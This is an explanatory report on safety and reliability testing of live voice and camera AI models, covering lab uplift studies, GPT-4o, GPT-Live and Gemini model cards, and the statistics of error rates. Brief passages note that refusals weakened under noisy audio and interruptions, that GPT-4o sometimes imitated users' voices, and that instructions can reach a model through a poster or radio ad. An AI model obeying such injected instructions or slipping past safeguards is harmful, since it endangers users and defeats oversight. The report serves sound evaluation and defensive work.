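*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that, while designing the study, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with video, sound and text. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers also found the interface distracting and mostly relied on its written instructions.

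The red button is a perceptual hallucination. A strong language prior is a plausible cause, since instructions for machines often mention buttons. For the final study, the team switched to typed questions and a reasoning model, o1, which seemed to solve the problem. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one made the difference.

In the final study, only ten people, none with laboratory experience, attempted a harmless three-day task. Three of the five with AI completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. After second attempts, the paper gives totals of four with AI and three with only the internet, but it describes only one further success in the internet group, which would make two. Experts also helped participants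 who got stuck, so those who succeeded did not do so entirely on their own.

Live guidance worked much better in a different setting. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes APEX, a system for cleanrooms, the dust-free rooms used to make products such as microchips. APEX follows the work in progress, points out errors, and overlays instructions on the wearer's view through a mixed-reality headset. Novices with APEX performed at an expert's level within a single session. Novices who had only the equipment manual failed to complete the process, or even start it, in the time the expert took.

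This is the clearest sign that live guidance can teach a hands-on skill quickly. But APEX was built for this kind of work, and a manual is a weak comparison. The result doesn't show how much more the novices learned with the camera than they could have by typing questions to a good chatbot. The test also didn't involve biology, where a mistake may not show until days later.

### What a text-only test can establish about a model that watches

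A text-only test is good evidence of what a model knows. If a model can't explain how to do something however clearly an expert asks, adding a camera is unlikely to supply the missing explanation. A low score on a text-only test of dangerous capability is therefore fairly reassuring about the same model with a camera, as long as the product doesn't delegate to a stronger model. OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-Live's dangerous capabilities covers the live models only when they don't delegate.

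A good result in text is harder to interpret. In the 20-step calculation, a written test might help to estimate p, the chance that the advice for each step works. It doesn't measure r, the share of mistakes that the user and the model catch between them. A model that watches the user work could raise r by noticing errors the user has missed. It could also lower p by misreading the scene, as in the case of the red button. These invented figures show how much the balance matters:

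| System | Step succeeds first time | Mistakes caught and repeated | Chance of completing 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text advice | 95% | 0% | 36% |
| Camera, equally accurate | 95% | 80% | 79% |
| Camera, twice as many mistakes | 90% | 80% | 57% |
| Camera, twice as many mistakes | 90% | 30% | 22% |

A system that makes twice as many mistakes as text advice can still be more helpful if enough of those mistakes are discovered. With these figures, the two are equally helpful when about 56% of the system's mistakes are discovered. A test that never shows the model a picture can't establish whether a product is above or below that point, so a model that can watch may give more or less help than the score suggests.

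For now, photographs probably add more than live video. AISI's results show that models can diagnose many problems when a person stops and sends a picture. Spotting a problem unprompted is harder. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of accident warnings, the best model gave a well-timed first warning about the right danger in only 20.0% of the dangerous videos. Laboratory mistakes may be easier to catch than accidents because some remain visible for minutes or hours, but they may look less unusual to a model that has rarely seen the procedure.

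A trial could measure the difference by giving groups of novices the same model with text only, with photographs or with live video, and recording how many of their mistakes the model catches. The task would have to be harmless. It would also have to be easy enough for a reasonable share of people to finish, or the trial could end as Hong and colleagues' did, with too few successes in any group to compare.

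## What developers test before release, and what the tests leave out

Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI turned many of its text tests into spoken ones. It used Voice Engine, its speech generator, to convert each question to audio, then graded a transcript of the model's reply. It graded the audio itself only where a transcript would be useless, as in tests for voice imitation.

OpenAI explains in the GPT-4o system card that converting written test questions into synthetic speech let it reuse existing questions and software, which greatly expanded the number of tests it could run. The method has other advantages. Testers already know the right answers, synthetic speech is cheap and involves no private recordings, and a developer can compare a model's spoken and typed results on the same questions.

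### Typed tests read aloud

GPT-4o handled refusals almost as well in speech as in text. It avoided unsafe replies to 95% of typed prompts and 93% of spoken ones, and it was about equally likely to refuse a harmless request whether it was typed or spoken. OpenAI calls this strong transfer from text to audio. But unsafe replies were 40% more common in response to spoken prompts (7% against 5%).

A model that refuses as well in speech as in text may still make more mistakes in speech. The GPT-4o system card includes 22 text-based evaluations of medical knowledge, and GPT-4o beat the last version of GPT-4 Turbo on 21 of them. OpenAI cautions that whether these results carry over to audio, as the refusals do, is an open question.

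OpenAI acknowledges that testing with synthetic speech may miss the effects of intonation, background noise and cross-talk. A synthetic voice will ask "Is the gas off?" clearly, with no radio playing and no second cook talking over it. Grading from transcripts also misses oddities in the model's own audio, such as sound effects or a sudden change of voice. The model may also get a question wrong because the speech generator garbled it.

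These gaps matter because OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety training was less effective when the audio was poor, when there was noise or an echo, and when someone interrupted the model. The 93% therefore probably overstates how well refusals hold up in a noisy kitchen, but OpenAI gives no rates, so the card doesn't show by how much.

OpenAI also hired more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and worked in four phases from March to June 2024. They used an internal tool in the first three phases. In the last, 65 of them held live conversations through the iPhone app, with video as well as sound. This last phase comes closer than anything else in the card to testing the product as people would use it. Red teaming is good for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, but it doesn't show how common they are.

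### Judging people by their voices

Some of the risks in the GPT-4o system card have no equivalent in a text chat. A model that hears could identify a stranger by their voice, or guess their intelligence, religion or income. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests, with some exceptions. It was allowed to name Abraham Lincoln as the source of "four score and seven years ago", and to describe an accent if it hedged ("they sound like they have a British accent").

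| Behaviour in GPT-4o | Early version | Released version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused to identify someone by voice when it should refuse | 83% | 98% |
| Identified a speaker when it should, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Responded properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

The last row is the card's closest test of perceptual hallucination, since nothing in a recording supports a claim about how clever someone sounds. But the test gives a model credit for declining or hedging, and doesn't check whether a speaker the model described as British was British.

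During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added a classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one and ends the conversation if they differ. The company reports that the classifier caught 100% of meaningful deviations in internal tests.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o treats speakers unequally by using Voice Engine to ask it questions in 27 voices, sampled from English speakers in many countries, and in three of OpenAI's official voices. GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices on four tests of knowledge and common sense, and its safety behaviour didn't vary. These results are reassuring about accents in clean synthetic speech.

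OpenAI ran most of its tests of dangerous capability on text alone. The exception was persuasion, which it also tested in speech. In a study with more than 3,800 people, spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted political opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person did. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk for persuasion and the text version barely medium. The two studies used different methods, so they don't show that speech is less persuasive, but they do show that a rating for text can't be assumed to apply to voice, where the risk could be higher or lower.

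### GPT-Live and recordings of real conversations

OpenAI had voice-specific tests by July 2026, when it published its card for GPT-Live. They used recordings of real conversations as well as synthetic speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Real conversations: older model | Real conversations: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: older model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
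| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Refusal to help with illicit behaviour improved greatly in both sets. Emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the model for company or support, is the only category in which the scores moved in opposite directions, rising by 19 points on synthetic speech and falling by six on real conversations. OpenAI notes that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous, with more persistent users, and that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to actual use. This seems especially likely for emotional reliance, which develops over many exchanges.

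OpenAI calls the fall a slight regression and adds that it isn't statistically significant. If the scores are the shares of replies that passed, failures rose from 12% to 18%. With n conversations for each model, the usual 95% margin on the six-point difference is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) ÷ n)

With 200 conversations, the margin of error is seven points, so the true change could be anything from a 13-point fall to a one-point rise. The fall would have become significant at about 270 conversations. Both figures treat the two sets of replies as independent, which is only approximate if both models had the same conversations. The card doesn't give the number of conversations, but it was probably small, and "not significant" here means that OpenAI can't tell whether the model got worse. The result gives some reason for concern, because a set built around the older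 models' failures should have favoured the new one.

GPT-Live-1 mini, the version free users get, scored 0.78 for emotional reliance in real conversations, the same as its predecessor. Its mental health score improved from 0.78 to 0.84, still below the paid version's 0.90.

It is also unclear whether GPT-Live received audio or only transcripts in the test on real conversations. OpenAI says it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's replies and then graded them. If the model received only the transcripts, the test included no accents or background noise. OpenAI says it used speech as the input for the synthetic set, but that speech was machine-generated, so the two tests may not have measured how well the model hears real people.

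Red teamers tried distorted audio, impersonation, speaker identification and voices that sound like a child's. They tested the models without the surrounding safeguards, starting before any safety training. OpenAI concludes that its fixes kept working in later rounds, but it publishes no figures for any of this testing.

The card gives no rate for factual errors or for reports of words or sounds that nobody made. OpenAI does publish some information about factual errors in its text models, and its October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has a section on hallucinations. The automated checks that run during a GPT-Live call don't fill the gap, because they look for potentially unsafe content, and a sentence like "Yes, it's off" is unsafe only if it is false.

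GPT-Live-1.1 reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October, and OpenAI published a separate card for it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), OpenAI describes the model as more reliable at recognising letters and numbers. This claim about perception matters to anyone who reads out a dose or an account number, but the article gives no figure for it. Testers could easily measure an error rate by having people read out thousands of known numbers and counting how often the model mishears them, for example by taking "fifteen" as "fifty".

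### The model behind the voice

The ruling that the GPT-Live models fall below the High threshold covers them only when they don't delegate work to a stronger model, although customers use them with delegation. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI argues that GPT-Live inherits the safeguards of whichever stronger model does the work, and that monitors can also end the call. For cybersecurity, it argues that the live models can't run code and have few tools of their own. OpenAI didn't run its tests for AI self-improvement because the live models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence.

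This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, and the argument about self-improvement seems sound. The argument about inherited safeguards is incomplete, because the stronger model's safeguards can act only on the text that the live model passes to it. If the live model mishears a caller, or leaves out an earlier remark that made the request suspicious, the stronger model may receive what looks like an innocent question. A test could compare how often the stronger model refuses the same harmful request when a person types it and when a caller speaks it to GPT-Live.

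The stronger model can also vary. In September, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who can pair it with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, a level above High. Astra has stronger protections to match, but a developer who pairs GPT-Live-1 with another company's model gets that company's safeguards instead. The release also supports telephone lines, which tend to carry poorer sound than an app does, and poor sound was among the conditions in which GPT-4o's refusals seemed to weaken.

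### Borrowed results in Google's cards

Google DeepMind relies even more on assessments of other models. Its March 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which Flash Live builds on, for known limitations, risks and mitigations. For dangerous capabilities, Google relies on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a mode for longer reasoning. That model didn't reach any of Google's capability thresholds, and Flash Live is less capable, so Google is confident that Flash Live is unlikely to reach them either.

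That reasoning is fairly strong for dangerous knowledge but weaker for help that depends on the model watching someone work, which the tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have measured.

Limitations don't carry over in the same way. A live model can have faults its parent lacks, because it has to answer within about a second and decide when to speak. The parent's card doesn't show how much worse Flash Live reasons when it has little time to think.

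The Flash Live card gives scores on three benchmarks, all of which use sound. None uses video, although the model accepts it. One benchmark was originally a typed test in which a model has to make a chain of travel bookings. Google synthesised speech for each prompt, much as OpenAI had done two years earlier, and Flash Live scored 90.8%, compared with 71.5% for its predecessor. The card lists the kinds of content safety evaluation Google carried out but doesn't give the results.

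Several products can be built on the same parent model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) describes a live translator that also builds on Gemini 3 Pro, even though a translator and a camera assistant can fail in very different ways. OpenAI does something similar with its text models, treating the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro. But those two products use the same underlying model, and OpenAI tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the difference could matter.

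### What the image tests cover

OpenAI ran its image tests directly on the released GPT-6 Astra model, but they check only whether the model replies safely to forbidden requests that come with a picture. OpenAI introduced these tests for ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product that could use a browser. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but the difference was not significant.

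A model that refuses to insult the person in a photograph will pass a refusal test even if it misidentifies the person as a dog. To test perception, a developer would have to ask harmless questions about pictures and check the answers against the pictures. Outsiders can also slip instructions to a model through its camera or microphone, for example on a poster or in a radio advertisement, so an assessment needs to cover such instructions too.

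### How many clean trials a low error rate needs

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The caution was about alignment tests, but it applies to other tests too, and simple arithmetic shows how far a test that finds no failures can be trusted.

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

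(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials with no failures | The true failure rate could still be |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In OpenAI's tests, a classifier caught 100% of GPT-4o's voice changes. If those tests used 500 samples, the classifier could still miss one in 167 voice changes.

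To show that a live model invents a sound in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, a developer would need about 30,000 trials with no invented sounds. If one turns up, the upper bound on the rate becomes about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the developer would need about 47,000. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, if the 150 million people who use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each had one conversation a week, 15,000 conversations a week would include an invented sound.

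Comparing two generations becomes harder still as error rates fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved its predecessor's error rate, a developer needs about 430 trials of each model if the rate fell from 10% to 5%, but about 470,000 of each if it fell from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. A test set that worked well for one generation can therefore be far too small for the next, and as models improve, a real difference between them is more likely to come out as "not significant".

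The number of clean trials a developer needs also depends on how reliably the grader catches failures, because a missed failure looks like a clean trial. If an automatic grader catches 80% of invented sounds, the developer needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it will produce about 300 false alarms in 30,000 trials, and a person will have to listen to every flagged trial to find out which failures are real.

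### Accents, noise and lighting

Typed questions vary mainly in their wording, but the input to a live model also varies with the voice, room, microphone and light. A developer who wanted to cover ten accents, five levels of background noise and four kinds of lighting would have to test 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations. At 30,000 trials for each combination, that is six million trials. If each trial lasted ten seconds, the full set would take nearly two years of continuous recording.

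Spreading the original 30,000 trials over the 200 combinations gives 150 for each. If the model makes no errors in those 150 trials, that shows only that its failure rate for that combination is below about 2%. A model can also meet the target overall while exceeding it in one combination. Suppose it fails once in 100 conversations for people with one accent, in one kind of noise and light, and never fails anywhere else. Its overall failure rate is then one in 20,000, which meets the target of one in 10,000, but the people in that group get errors at 100 times the target rate.

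The developer can use fewer trials by running 30,000 for each accent, 300,000 in all, and spreading them evenly over the kinds of noise and lighting. Every accent, noise level and kind of light then gets at least 30,000 trials. This design will find an accent that the model handles badly in all conditions, but it could easily miss a problem that appears only when several conditions coincide, such as an unfamiliar accent in a noisy street.

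The rule of three assumes independent trials, and a thousand questions in one voice are far from independent if the difficulty lies in the voice. OpenAI used 27 voices to test GPT-4o. Even if the model had handled all 27 perfectly, about one voice in ten could still give it serious trouble. To lower that figure, OpenAI would have to test more voices rather than ask more questions in each.

This explains much of the appeal of typed tests and synthetic speech. A developer can generate six million spoken questions without recruiting volunteers, and mix in recorded noise at any volume. These would precisely measure how the model handles synthetic speech, but users care about how it handles real speech, which a few thousand real recordings would measure much less precisely. Developers probably need both, with the real recordings used to check whether results on synthetic speech predict results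 on real speech.

### What an adequate assessment could require

European rules leave open how much of this testing a developer has to do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to document which types of input a model accepts, such as text, images, audio and video. For the most capable models, it also asks for evaluations in the types of input and output relevant to the large-scale risk being assessed.

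Under that wording, a developer cannot ignore camera input where it adds to the risk. But the developer first judges whether it is relevant, and could reasonably decide that a typed test is enough to assess a model's knowledge of biology. This part of the code is mostly meant for large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, rather than errors like misreading a gas knob.

A stricter assessment would start by testing the product in the form people use. For a live model with a camera, that means the real app, a moving picture, ordinary noise, real delays and whichever stronger model it delegates to. The test should include long stretches in which nothing happens, since Whisper invented sentences during silence. Graders would need the original recording as well as the transcript, and would count omissions and late answers as well as false statements. Asking the same questions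 in typed form would show how much worse the model performs in the live setting. If the difference were small and stable over several releases, the developer would have a much better case for going back to typed tests.

The next requirement concerns pass marks. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, argues that a medical voice system shouldn't be able to make up for a dangerous weakness with good results elsewhere. He divides the assessment into six areas:

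- whether the system recognises speech that matters clinically
- whether it preserves what the patient meant
- whether its advice fits local medical practice
- whether it recognises danger and can bring in a person
- whether the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it
- who is responsible for the system

Before testing, the developer states what the system is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. The system then has to pass in each area separately. For example, a hypothetical system that scores 98% in five areas and 60% at recognising danger would average 92%. It would pass if only the average had to reach 90%, but fail if every area did. Hussein describes a hypothetical system for following up Somali-speaking patients after surgery, in which one missed warning sign could block the release despite good average results.

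Hussein describes the framework as an untested proposal, and deliberately sets no universal pass marks. Separate pass marks are a good idea for a model whose failures fall on particular groups, but the rule of three still applies to each one. A system that misses 1% of warning signs will miss none in a test of 100, and pass, 37% of the time. Adding more pass marks also makes a good system more likely to fail. If it has a 95% chance of passing in each of six areas, and the results are independent, it has only a 74% chance of passing them all. Each area needs its own large enough test, which makes the assessment expensive.

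The expense is easier to justify where errors do more harm. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* recommends randomised trials for voice agents that suggest treatments, and lighter studies of usability and everyday use for those that handle administration or general health education. By the same logic, a developer could release a live model for chatting about recipes with fairly little evidence, but would need more for one it advertises to blind people for reading medicine labels. This distinction is difficult to apply to general-purpose products because the same app does both.

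No test before release will cover every room and voice, so developers have to do some of the measuring after release. OpenAI already uses its text monitoring on GPT-Live to track how common problems are and to detect abuse. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, focuses on misuse and misalignment in its section on released products. A camera assistant that misreads a label for a well-meaning user is an example of neither, and the user may never report the error because they don't know it happened.

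To find such errors, a developer could take a random sample of conversations from people who agree to it and have annotators compare what the model said with the recording. Checking 30,000 conversations a week would cover about one in 5,000 of ChatGPT's voice and dictation users, if each had one conversation. People who agree to share recordings may differ from those who don't, and a live camera also captures bystanders who haven't agreed to it. But the sample would include accents, settings such as kitchens, and bad phone lines that developers didn't think to test.

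A developer would have to keep sampling because the product keeps changing. GPT-Live-1.1 arrived in ChatGPT just over three months after GPT-Live-1. A developer can also change the stronger model behind either one without changing the voice that callers hear, so each error count needs a record of which pair of models answered.
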